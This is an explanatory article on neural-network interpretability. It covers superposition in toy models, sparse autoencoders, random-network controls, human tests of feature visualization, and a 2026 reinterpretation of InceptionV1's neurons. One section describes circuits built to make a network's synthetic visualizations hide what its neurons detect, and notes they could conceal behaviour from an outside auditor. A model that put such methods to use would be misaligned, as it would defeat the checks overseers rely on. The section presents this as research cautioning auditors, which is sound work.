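To test the idea properly, researchers needed a network whose features they knew in advance. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built one at the AI company Anthropic, where Olah was now working. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, and each number is a feature by definition. The network compresses the list into a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers and then tries to recover the original:

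$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$. The entry of $W^{\top}W$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is $W_i\cdot W_j$, the overlap between the directions for features $i$ and $j$. If this overlap isn't zero, an active feature $j$ changes the output for feature $i$. Elhage and colleagues called this effect interference.

They controlled two properties of the data. Sparsity, $S$, is the probability that a feature is zero. Otherwise its value is random between 0 and 1. Importance, $I_i$, is how much an error in feature $i$ counts in the loss that training minimises:

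$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

Sparsity and importance both have counterparts in vision. Curves and dog heads are sparse features because most positions in a photograph contain neither. A detector for floppy ears is important to a network that has to classify a hundred breeds of dog.

Without the ReLU, the network never stores more than $m$ features. In that case, with slightly simplified data, the loss behaves like

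$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\big)^2+\sum_{i\neq j}I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features, and the right-hand sum rises when their directions overlap. Once the network has no perpendicular directions left, adding another feature always raises the right-hand sum more than it lowers the left-hand sum. The network therefore keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest.

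The ReLU changes this because it can remove negative interference. If two features' directions overlap negatively, activating one pushes the other's output below zero, and the ReLU sets that output to zero. In the simplest case, with two features and one dimension, the network can represent one feature and drop the other, or give them opposite directions, $W=(1,-1)$, so that positive values of $h$ represent the first feature and negative values represent the second.

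Each feature is active with probability $p=1-S$. If the network drops the second feature, it minimizes the loss by always outputting that feature's average, which gives a loss of $I_2(p/3-p^2/4)$. If the features share the dimension, errors occur only when both are active, and the loss is $(I_1+I_2)\,p^2/6$. With $I_1=1$ and features that are active half the time, sharing gives a lower loss only if the second feature is at least two thirds as important as the first. When features are active a tenth of the time, the second needs to be only about 6% as important.

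Elhage and colleagues trained networks across a range of feature sparsities and importances. They found fairly sharp boundaries between dropping a feature, having it share a dimension, and giving it a dimension of its own. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without the bias, and found that one of the transitions is gradual.

### Five features in a pentagon

A network with five features and two dimensions shows how the bias helps. When the features are always active, the network represents the two most important ones at right angles and drops the others. At 80% sparsity it represents four, in two opposite pairs. At 90% it represents all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

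Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the others are 144 degrees apart. If the directions have length 1, their overlaps are cos 72° ≈ 0.31 and cos 144° ≈ −0.81. When only feature 1 is active, at full strength, the five totals before the ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the two negative values, but the two neighbours still appear slightly active.

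A negative bias can remove these as well. It also lowers the output for feature 1, so the weights have to grow to compensate. If each direction has length $r$, then feature 1 should come out as 1 and its neighbours as 0:

$$r^2+b=1,\qquad r^2\cos 72^\circ+b=0$$

This gives $r^2\approx1.45$ and $b\approx-0.45$. The table shows the outputs with and without these changes.

| Active features, at full strength | Bias and weights | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
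|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no bias, length 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 | bias −0.45, longer weights | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | no bias, length 1 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | bias −0.45, longer weights | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The recovery in the second row is perfect only for a feature at full strength. A feature at half strength comes out as 0.28, and one below 0.31 comes out as zero. For a single active feature of random strength, the total squared error averages about 0.064 with no bias, 0.032 with the second row's bias and 0.018 with a bias half as large. Consistent with this, Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks learn a slight negative bias and somewhat larger weights.

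The last two rows show what goes wrong when features occur together. Features 1 and 3 are present, but the strongest output is for feature 2, which is absent. With the larger bias, it is the only output. Sparsity matters because it makes features less likely to occur together. Two or more of the five features are active in 81% of cases if each is active half the time, but in only 8% if each is active a tenth of the time.

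Larger networks have room for more features. A space with $m$ dimensions has only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $m$. A network can't use all of them, because the small overlaps add up when several features are active at once. Results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, suggest that at a fixed sparsity the number of features a network can store grows only in proportion to $m$.

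Which features share space depends on which ones occur together. When Elhage and colleagues made features appear together, the network tended to give them perpendicular directions, but it tended to let mutually exclusive features interfere. This fits the explanation of the cars and dogs, though the car circuit helped inspire the theory and so isn't an independent test of it.

### From directions to neurons

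The pentagon network demonstrates superposition, but it has no neurons in the usual sense. Rotating all the directions in $W$ together changes neither their overlaps nor the output, so no axis of $h$ is special. InceptionV1 applies a ReLU to each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons.

Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another network that also had a ReLU on the hidden layer, this time to compute the absolute value of each feature. This takes two neurons per feature if features don't share neurons, since $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, but the network had only 40 neurons for 100 features. With dense features, each neuron responded to one feature. As sparsity increased, some neurons became polysemantic while others, mostly those for the most important features, stayed pure. So a network can compute with features in superposition as well as store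 them, and pure and mixed neurons can coexist, as they seemed to in InceptionV1.

Many of the mixed neurons had one feature with a large weight and others with small weights. A researcher who looked only at the inputs that activated such a neuron most strongly would think it had a single meaning. Any estimate of how many neurons respond to only one feature therefore depends on how much of the activation range the researcher examines.

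Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, so there is little doubt about the toy networks. It is harder to determine how much carries over to real networks, because nobody has a list of their true features to check against. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over but were much less sure about the pentagons and other neat shapes. They also found a possible link to adversarial examples.

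### Other reasons for several meanings

Polysemanticity is a property researchers observe in neurons, and superposition is one explanation for it. The 2020 paper used "superposition" to mean that a network spreads a feature across several neurons, while the 2022 paper used it to mean that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

A network can spread features across shared neurons without representing more features than it has neurons. Suppose one neuron's activation is car + ½ dog and another's is ½ car + dog. Both respond to cars and dogs, but there are only two features and two neurons. Subtracting half of the second activation from the first leaves ¾ car, with no interference from dog. The circuit that spreads cars into dog neurons could work this way. Showing superposition in the later sense would require showing that the layer holds too many features for such a calculation,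 or finding the errors that interference should cause.

Neurons may also become polysemantic by accident, as Lecomte and colleagues argued in 2024. A neuron with random initial weights responds slightly to many features, and training may strengthen several of these responses even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Another cause of polysemantic neurons is the loss used in training. Researchers at Anthropic trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which makes superposition impossible, and still got polysemantic neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) explains this with an example in which a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each call for a different prediction. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly in that case and has to guess among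 three options in the others, so its average loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx0.82$. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two options, and the loss is $\ln 2\approx0.69$, so the neuron with two meanings gives better predictions.

The calculation applies to cross-entropy, the loss that language models and most image classifiers use, but it may not apply to the squared error used in the toy networks. The calculation undermines the assumption that a network without superposition would have readable neurons.

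The layer might also represent some features as something other than directions. Or the person may have missed what the inputs have in common. Olah and colleagues knew this could happen, since many neurons had puzzled them before they found a simple explanation, but they were confident that no such explanation existed for 4e:55.

### The remedy moves to language models

In language models, neurons with one clear meaning seemed to be rare, so the problem was more urgent than in vision. Elhage and colleagues also wanted to be able to rule out certain kinds of harmful behaviour, such as deliberate deception, and thought a complete list of a model's features would make this much easier. If every feature had its own neuron, researchers could make the list by going through the neurons, but with superposition this search would miss features.

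"Toy Models of Superposition" describes two basic remedies, which researchers could also combine. They could train models that have no superposition, or look for the hidden directions in an ordinary model after training.

Anthropic had already tried changing the model with SoLU, short for softmax linear unit. This replaces the usual ReLU with

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(a)_i=a_i\,\frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

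so that strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones in the same layer. The aim was to make it costly to spread a feature over many neurons. More neurons did become interpretable, but according to Bricken and colleagues, this may have made the remaining neurons even harder to read. Together with the polysemantic neurons in the networks without superposition, this persuaded them to give up on changing the model.

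Bricken and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to try to recover the features that a layer stores in overlapping directions. They tested the method on a very small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with one layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 directions on eight billion activation patterns, and concentrated on one with 4,096.

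One learned direction responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which the direction was active. That share was 98% at high activation and 25% at the lowest. No single neuron matched the direction, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers forced the direction to a high value, the model began to produce Arabic script. This was good evidence that the model uses the direction, because the autoencoder was trained only on the layer's activity and not on its effect on the output.

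### Rating neurons and features blind

A few well-chosen examples could be exceptions, so Bricken and colleagues also compared typical features with typical neurons. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. To avoid judging only the strongest responses, the team divided each activation range into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from across the whole range, for a total of 412 rated intervals.

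For each feature or neuron, Jermyn wrote an interpretation and scored it on confidence, fit with the examples, specificity and whether the effect on the model's next-token prediction made sense. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis.

The gap is probably too large to be an artefact of the scoring, but the exact figures are uncertain because a single rater, who was also an author, did all the scoring. The sample also left out 460 of the 4,096 features because they were never or almost never active. Automated tests also favoured features over neurons. Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation for each feature and neuron, then used it to predict which tokens the feature or neuron would make more likely. Its accuracy was 74% for features and 58% for neurons, against 50% for guessing.

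Readable features may still miss much of what a layer does. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides. With the largest autoencoder, it kept 94.5%.

Larger autoencoders also split features into finer ones. With 512 directions, the team found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. With 4,096, they found three: one for letters, one for digits and one for strings that encode readable text. These distinctions are real, but as with the curve detectors, the layer probably does not have a fixed number of features to find. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description.

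The neurons in this experiment came from a small language model, so their low scores don't measure how readable InceptionV1's neurons are. Gorton later applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1, but only to the first five layers, and 4e:55 is well beyond them.

### Readable features in random networks

If autoencoders reveal what a network has learned, they should find much less in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, and with the same models before training.

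They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge which of the marked tokens in a set of passages had activated the feature. In the largest model they tested, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Several measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations were also similar.

The researchers suggested that text already has sparse structure, which random weights largely preserve. Each token enters the model as its own fixed list of numbers, so an autoencoder can find a direction for a particular word even if the model has learned nothing about it. The explanation "fires on this word" is then correct and easy to test. A control experiment supports this account, since scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave a token new random numbers each time it appeared.

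This is a serious problem for studies that rely on automated scores alone. It matters less for *Towards Monosemanticity*, which included a control that shuffled the weights of its small transformer. Features from the shuffled model mostly responded to single tokens, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. Part of the blind rating also depended on whether a feature had a sensible effect on the model's predictions, which random weights would not normally produce.

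Heap and colleagues also found differences between trained and random models. In smaller models, such as the one with 70 million weights, random versions scored worse than trained ones, though the gap narrowed as models grew. They also measured how many tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if those layers represented more abstract ideas, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. Another group had found that autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones.

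The autoencoders find learned features, but a high readability score doesn't prove that a particular feature was learned. Heap and colleagues recommended that researchers routinely compare their results with those from a random network. Changing a feature to see what happens is also more informative than scoring its description, because the change has to affect what the model does.

Even a correct list of features would leave a version of the 25-connections problem unsolved. The calculated weight between two unrelated features can be large just because their directions overlap with those of other features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, describe these weights as a central obstacle to explaining a model's circuits in general. To avoid them, Anthropic's researchers had turned to tracing how a model produces its answer to a single input, where most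 features are inactive and their weights don't matter.

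## Whether synthetic images show what a neuron detects

The claim that neuron 4e:55 responds to unrelated things relied heavily on synthetic images, as did the labels researchers gave many other neurons. Researchers had made such images since 2009, but until 2020 apparently nobody had measured how well the images help people predict a hidden neuron's behaviour.

### What a synthetic image establishes

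The main argument for feature visualization is that it separates what excites a neuron from what merely appears alongside it. If optimisation keeps adding eyes to an image, then eyes excite the neuron, at least in that image. But the neuron's label is supposed to describe how it responds to photographs, and it may not respond to eyes there.

Optimised images usually excite a neuron far more than any photograph does, so they reveal little about its ordinary activity. They also depend on the regularisers used to make them, which researchers refined partly to make the images look better. And a single image can suggest the wrong label. In *Feature Visualization*, one image for neuron 143 in mixed4a showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. But a more varied set included images without eyes, and the photographs that excited the neuron included a spoon with a fur-like texture,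 so the neuron seemed to respond mostly to fur.

### Tests on people

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well synthetic images help people predict a neuron's response. Participants saw reference images for a neuron in InceptionV1, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. The references were either synthetic images or, as a simple baseline, photographs. In an experiment with ten people, accuracy was 82% with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. People were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

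A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between lay participants and those who knew convolutional networks. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Photographs also led to higher accuracy for neurons that the 2017 article had identified as especially easy to interpret.

Synthetic images clearly carry some information, but this task favours photographs because the new images are photographs too. People can also do well on it by noticing things that merely accompany the cause. If every photograph that excites a wheel detector shows a road, the road is a useful clue. The task therefore could not test whether synthetic images isolate causes, which is their supposed advantage.

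After reviewers and audiences commented on the group's first study, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed a test of causal understanding, reported in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They made two copies of photographs that strongly excited a neuron and covered a 90 × 90 pixel square in each copy, about a sixth of the image. They placed the square to reduce the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that still excited the neuron more.

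The participants were 323 crowdworkers and two of the study's authors, who did the task as experts. Crowdworkers scored about 68% with synthetic images and 60% with no references. They scored 66% or 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. The experts did only slightly better. The simple rule of choosing the copy that hides less of the main object scored 63%.

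The scores were low in every condition, so the task may have been too difficult. A large square can hide several things at once, and people did better when the two squares' effects differed more. People got no more causal information from synthetic images than from photographs, on a task where synthetic images should have had the advantage, but this doesn't show that synthetic images lack that information.

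### Larger and newer models

Larger models might be easier to interpret, because a network with more neurons can represent more features without sharing neurons between them. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this by using the original task to compare nine models, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The study collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 neurons, and about 76,000 of those responses passed its quality checks.

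With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for all the models, and neither larger models nor more training data improved it. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer ViT, did worse than InceptionV1. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs in every model where the study compared them. However, researchers had developed the method for generating synthetic images mostly on InceptionV1, so its results on other models partly reflect how well it transfers.

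The study also found that people's understanding of the neurons was shallow. In the standard task, people chose between the two ImageNet photographs that excited the neuron most and least. For two models, the researchers made the task harder by replacing the most exciting photograph with one that still excited the neuron more than 99% of the others did, and the least exciting one with a similarly less extreme choice. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images.

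These neurons may respond to something different at lower activations, as some neurons in the toy models of superposition did. Zimmermann and colleagues thought this unlikely because the activations form one smooth peak instead of separate clusters. But a neuron with one strong response and several weaker ones could also produce a smooth peak.

### A network with false visualizations

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose synthetic images have nothing to do with how they process photographs. In one example, they started with a neuron $F$ that responds to feathers and a neuron $D$ that responds to donuts. They added a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, including the noise from which optimisation starts. With a large constant $k$, the rest of the circuit amounts to

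$$B=\mathrm{ReLU}(D-kE),\qquad C=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(F-k(1-E)\big),\qquad A=\mathrm{ReLU}(B+C)$$

| Input | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 1 | 0 | F | F |
| Synthetic image | 0 | D | 0 | D |

Researchers have built a circuit that makes a neuron's synthetic image differ from what the neuron detects in photographs. In one example, a neuron detects feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut. Adding such a circuit to every neuron in InceptionV1's last layer reduced ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The researchers could also make the visualizations show a fixed pattern of their choice, such as the Mona Lisa.

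Another version needs no classifier and relies on the fact that synthetic images excite neurons more than photographs do. The researchers added units to a layer of a different network, ResNet-50. These units stay at zero for photographs and become active only when excitation rises above the levels photographs cause. The synthetic images for all 512 neurons in the layer then became nearly the same, and the network's accuracy did not change.

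Ordinary training is unlikely to produce these circuits, but a company could build one to hide something from an outside auditor. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advised against relying on feature visualization for such audits.

They then checked whether an unaltered InceptionV1 also processes synthetic images and photographs differently. They used neurons in the last layer because each one stands for a known class. At each earlier layer, they compared the activations for a class's synthetic image with those for photographs of that class. They scaled the similarity scores so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant no more similar than photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

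Geirhos and colleagues compared how the channels in a layer respond to synthetic images and to photographs, and concluded that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. The measurement doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because it covers all the channels in the layer, including many that may not matter for the class. A synthetic image with repeated eyes and no normal background will produce different responses from a photograph in many channels, even if the few important ones respond in the same way. A more informative test would weight each channel by its effect on the class score. Still, the result means researchers can't simply assume that a network processes both kinds of image in the same way.

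### What the extremes of a function can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on what the images can guarantee. They treated a neuron's activation as a function $f$ of the input and assumed that visualization works perfectly, giving the inputs that produce the lowest and highest activations, along with those two values. They then asked how well someone could use this information to predict $f(x)$ for a new image $x$.

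A person who ignores the images and always guesses halfway between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no way of using the images guarantees anything better. For any prediction rule that turns these extremes into a predicted function $\hat f$, and any network, there is another network with the same extremes for which

$$\max_x\,\big|f(x)-\hat f(x)\big|\;\ge\;\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

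The images can't even guarantee a correct answer about whether a new input is closer to the neuron's maximum or its minimum.

Even simple functions have this problem. Suppose $x_1$ measures how much an image shows eyes and $x_2$ how much it shows fur, each from 0 to 1, and compare two neurons:

$$f_1=0.9\,x_1+0.1\,x_2,\qquad f_2=0.1\,x_1+0.9\,x_2$$

Suppose one neuron responds strongly to eyes or fur, and another responds strongly only when both are present. Both neurons' activations are lowest when there are no eyes or fur and highest when there is plenty of both, so their synthetic images would be the same. But for an image with eyes and no fur, the first neuron's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1.

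These proofs are about the worst case. A collection of photographs would also fail by this standard, since a sufficiently flexible function can match a neuron on every photograph and do anything on other images. The neurons of trained networks are evidently more predictable than that, or people would not have reached 82%. The method itself guarantees very little, so any confidence in the images has to come from evidence about trained networks.

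### The case for combining evidence

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues used synthetic images as one of seven arguments about curve detectors. They argued that a synthetic image establishes a cause of a neuron's firing, while photographs show how the neuron behaves in practice and whether it also responds to a second kind of thing. The weights provide a further check.

Geirhos and colleagues largely agreed. They recommended using feature visualization to come up with hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside other evidence. But they warned that looking at photographs as well as synthetic images may not be enough, because people can also manipulate a network to change which photographs activate a neuron most.

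In the 2021 occlusion test, participants did no better with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images than with either kind alone. This is some evidence against the defence, but participants spent only about four to nine seconds on each answer and never saw the network's weights. The Clarity team had months to study a handful of neurons and could trace their connections, and none of these experiments tested that way of working.

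However, the researchers did not always follow their own advice. In 2026, Cammarata concluded that weak tools, including synthetic images that tended to look like dogs, had made the later layers of InceptionV1 seem less coherent than they were.

### Clearer images, weaker evidence

Researchers have continued to improve feature visualization. One method, MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves, fixes each wave's strength at a level typical of photographs, and changes only how the waves line up. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to visualize the neurons behind a classifier's decision, as a step towards explaining that decision in words.

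Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, found that MACO and older methods still produced repetitive, confusing patterns in newer networks. They stopped maximising the neuron's activation and instead made the synthetic image resemble real ones from the network's point of view. They collected photographs or cropped patches that excite the neuron, and recorded the activations they produce in earlier layers. For each channel, they sorted these activations by size and did the same for the synthetic image. If $z_{(i)}$ and $r_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th smallest values in the two lists, the method adjusts the image to reduce

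$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(z_{(i)}-r_{(i)}\big)^2$$

The method discourages repetition because an image with dozens of eyes produces too many high values in an eye channel. For hidden neurons, Görgün and colleagues also weighted each activation by its estimated relevance to the neuron. Without this weighting, the image for a beak detector might include grass, because birds often stand on it.

VITAL's images were easier for people to understand. But an image that copies the statistics of photographs can also copy their misleading correlations, which the relevance weights have to remove. Something can therefore appear in one of these images without exciting the neuron, which makes the images weaker evidence of what causes it to respond.

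Human tests have become more common in this work. VITAL included one, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used an occlusion task with 191 participants to compare visualization methods.

### Descriptions in words

Other researchers have tried to describe vision neurons in words automatically. An early system, Network Dissection, compared the regions where a neuron was active with regions that people had labelled in photographs. Many newer systems give a language model the images that excite a neuron most and ask what they have in common. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), for example, a model writes one sentence based on up to five samples, with instructions not to hedge. It then has to distinguish new samples that excite the feature from random ones. This test is easy because even a vague description may rule out most random images.

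Human evaluations of the descriptions have had a similar weakness. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, pointed out that most evaluations test only whether a description fits the images that activate a neuron most. If a neuron responds only to dalmatians, "animal" fits all of those images but wrongly implies that the neuron also responds to cats and horses. The researchers instead measured the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the described thing across all images.

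Having three people label every image costs about $600 for each description. The results are also sensitive to labeling mistakes, because most concepts are rare. The crowdworkers gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. If 100 of 10,000 photographs contain a lizard, they would correctly mark about 87 of those and wrongly mark almost 1,300 others. Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the cost about 150-fold by concentrating on the most informative images and combining several people's answers with an image model's estimate.

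In a comparison on two vision models, Linear Explanations performed best overall, ahead of newer methods in which language models write the descriptions. It describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". A fluent sentence is evidently not always the most accurate description, especially for a neuron with several meanings.

Researchers can also test a description of a neuron by generating images from it. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) gives the description to an image generator and measures how many of the resulting images excite the neuron. For a neuron that detects dalmatians, this would show that "animal" is too broad, since most generated animals would not be dalmatians. However, a generator asked for a bird may also add a branch and some sky, and the neuron may be responding to those. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies the same approach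 to neurons in the monkey visual system, using a model to predict their responses.

### The same problem in language models

Feature visualization does not transfer easily to language models. A pixel can change by a tiny amount, but text consists of separate tokens, so a word cannot be changed slightly in the same way. A commenter on the forum post *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code* identified this as one of the main difficulties. Researchers have instead mostly collected passages that strongly activate a neuron or a learned feature, and had a language model describe them.

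These descriptions have the same validity problem. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata now attributes much of the apparent confusion in neurons that seem uninterpretable to the tools. For instance, one neuron responded to the Titanic but also seemed to have unrelated functions. It was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", but the tool missed this because it considered only the preceding text. Heap and colleagues showed with random networks that descriptions can also score too well.

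*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests descriptions of language-model neurons in several ways, including simulating a neuron's activity and writing new inputs for it. Writing inputs revives part of the original idea of feature visualization, but a describer proposes whole passages instead of small changes to pixels.

This question is partly answered for vision models. The standard synthetic images help people predict how a neuron responds to photographs, but example photographs help at least as much and often more. Researchers have dropped the harder question of how often an expert who combines synthetic images, photographs and weights describes a neuron correctly. Descriptions also need checking in language models, where researchers now test them more directly than the Clarity team did.

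## The 2026 re-examination of InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, took back that essay's two best-known examples of a network mixing unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that neuron 4e:55 was never a cat-and-car neuron, and that the circuit leading from cars to dogs was not a case of superposition. Cammarata also claims that most neurons in image and language models have a function a person can state. If so, researchers can study a network's own neurons directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder to disentangle them.

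"Clean" here means that the things a neuron responds to belong together for a reason a person can follow, even if they are different kinds of object. Cammarata calls the essay informal and its main idea a working hypothesis. Cammarata works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability and so has a commercial interest in the claim that people can understand AI models.

### A V shape instead of cats and cars

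Cammarata now interprets 4e:55 as a V-shape detector. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese press report on the essay, lists things that excite the neuron: the pointed face of a fox, a jet of flame, the tapering front of a car and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels inhibit it.

Before the ReLU, a neuron's total can be positive or negative, and the inputs that push it furthest in each direction are its two poles. Looking at both poles helps to choose between labels. For example, "pointed rather than round" gives a reason to expect balls and wheels at the negative pole, but "cat or car" doesn't. The negative pole is evidence about what the neuron's weights distinguish, but InceptionV1's ReLU turns every negative total into zero, so later layers can't use this neuron to tell a ball from a patch of empty sky.

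The flames and the spray are the most persuasive examples, since they have neither fur nor headlights. The cat legs are harder to explain. Olah and colleagues listed them separately from cat faces and car fronts in 2020, and legs are often parallel rather than V-shaped. Splayed legs do form a V, but an upside-down one. The legs may also have been an artefact of the synthetic images that the 2020 description relied on. Until someone checks, the new label covers the cat faces and car fronts but not the cat legs.

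People can find a shared shape in almost any two objects if they look long enough, so the V needs the kind of test the Clarity team ran on the curve detectors. Researchers could draw plain Vs at different angles and widths and see whether they excite the neuron as much as photographs do. They could compare cats with narrow faces to cats with round ones, and splayed legs to parallel legs. They could also check the weights. Neuron 55 belongs to the layer's 1×1 branch, which takes input from one position at a time and so can't assemble a V from its two sides. If the neuron detects Vs, its strongest inputs from the previous layer should already respond to pointed shapes or to their parts.

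### Dogs and cars that face the camera

Cammarata and Olah found the car circuit in 2019. It was the only example of superposition in a circuit that they published and the only one Cammarata ever saw. Cammarata knows of no others published since.

In the original reading, a car detector in mixed4c spread its output over several dog neurons in the next layer. In the new reading, those neurons detect whether an object faces the camera, with matching left and right sides, rather than whether it is a dog. This applies to a car seen head-on as well as a dog looking into the lens. According to Leiphone, Cammarata's team used automated agents to trace gradients through the circuit and cut connections to see what changed. They found that the car signal passed through these pose neurons to circuits that identify cars and circuits that identify dogs.

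The original interpretation also required a later neuron to recover "car" from the combination of dog neurons. Otherwise, the network could not use the car information stored in them. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network recovers "car" this way. A search can miss a mechanism that relies on many small weights, but *Zoom In* never showed one either, so the circuit is no longer good evidence for superposition.

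If the pose interpretation is correct, cars photographed from the front should excite these neurons much more than cars photographed from the side, even when both excite the earlier car detector equally. This would be easy to test.

If the reading is right, some of the practical difficulty remains. A neuron for "facing the camera" that supports dog classes also supports them slightly when the object is a car, and other neurons have to cancel that support, just as they would if the neuron mixed dogs and cars arbitrarily. But unlike an arbitrary mixture, a person can describe this neuron in a phrase and predict which other objects will excite it.

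### Why the synthetic images showed animals

Cammarata blames both mistakes partly on feature visualization, which adds anything to an image that raises a neuron's activation, even slightly. ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that the network has many detectors for whiskers and fur, which connect weakly to many later neurons. A synthetic image of a V therefore acquires whiskers. The problem was worse in the car circuit. Once the image began to look like a dog, small changes could only make it more dog-like, so the optimisation never reached the other objects that excite the neuron.

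A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a neuron's activation is

$$a=0.95\,s+0.05\,f$$

where $s$ measures how clearly the image shows a V and $f$ how much fur it shows, each from 0 to 1. Across photographs in which the two vary equally and independently, the V accounts for more than 99% of the variation in $a$, because the contributions to the variance go with the squares of the weights. But the image that maximises $a$ has $s=1$ and $f=1$, so it shows a V covered in fur.

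To avoid this, Cammarata's team tuned the regularisers so that the optimisation stayed close to activations that real photographs produce, and compared the results at both poles. This probably removes some spurious animals, but as with VITAL, the images can also copy things that merely appear together in photographs. Adjusting the settings until the images look coherent is also risky, because coherence is what the team concludes from them.

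### Training the network again

The reinterpretations concern one neuron and one circuit in the original model. Cammarata trained new networks to find out why that model's deep layers seemed so jumbled.

| Network | What Cammarata found |
|---|---|
| InceptionV1's original design, trained again | Deep layers still messy, though the least readable neurons had spread into related things |
| Improved design, same size and training data | 99–100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret |
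| Improved design, over a 300-fold range of sizes | Broadly readable at every size |
| InceptionV1 with mixed3b cut from 480 neurons to 10 | All ten readable, each covering more than before |

Other researchers had introduced the improvements over the years to help deep layers learn, not to make neurons readable. According to Leiphone, the estimate at the time was that about 5% of the original model's last layer was readable. Cammarata describes the improved network as the first non-trivial one that feels mostly understood, and has put its neurons online for anyone to browse.

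Because the size and training data stayed the same, a shortage of neurons can't fully explain the old model's polysemanticity. A network of that size can learn ImageNet and still have readable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata argues that design faults made the later layers "overflow", and that weak tools made them look worse than they were.

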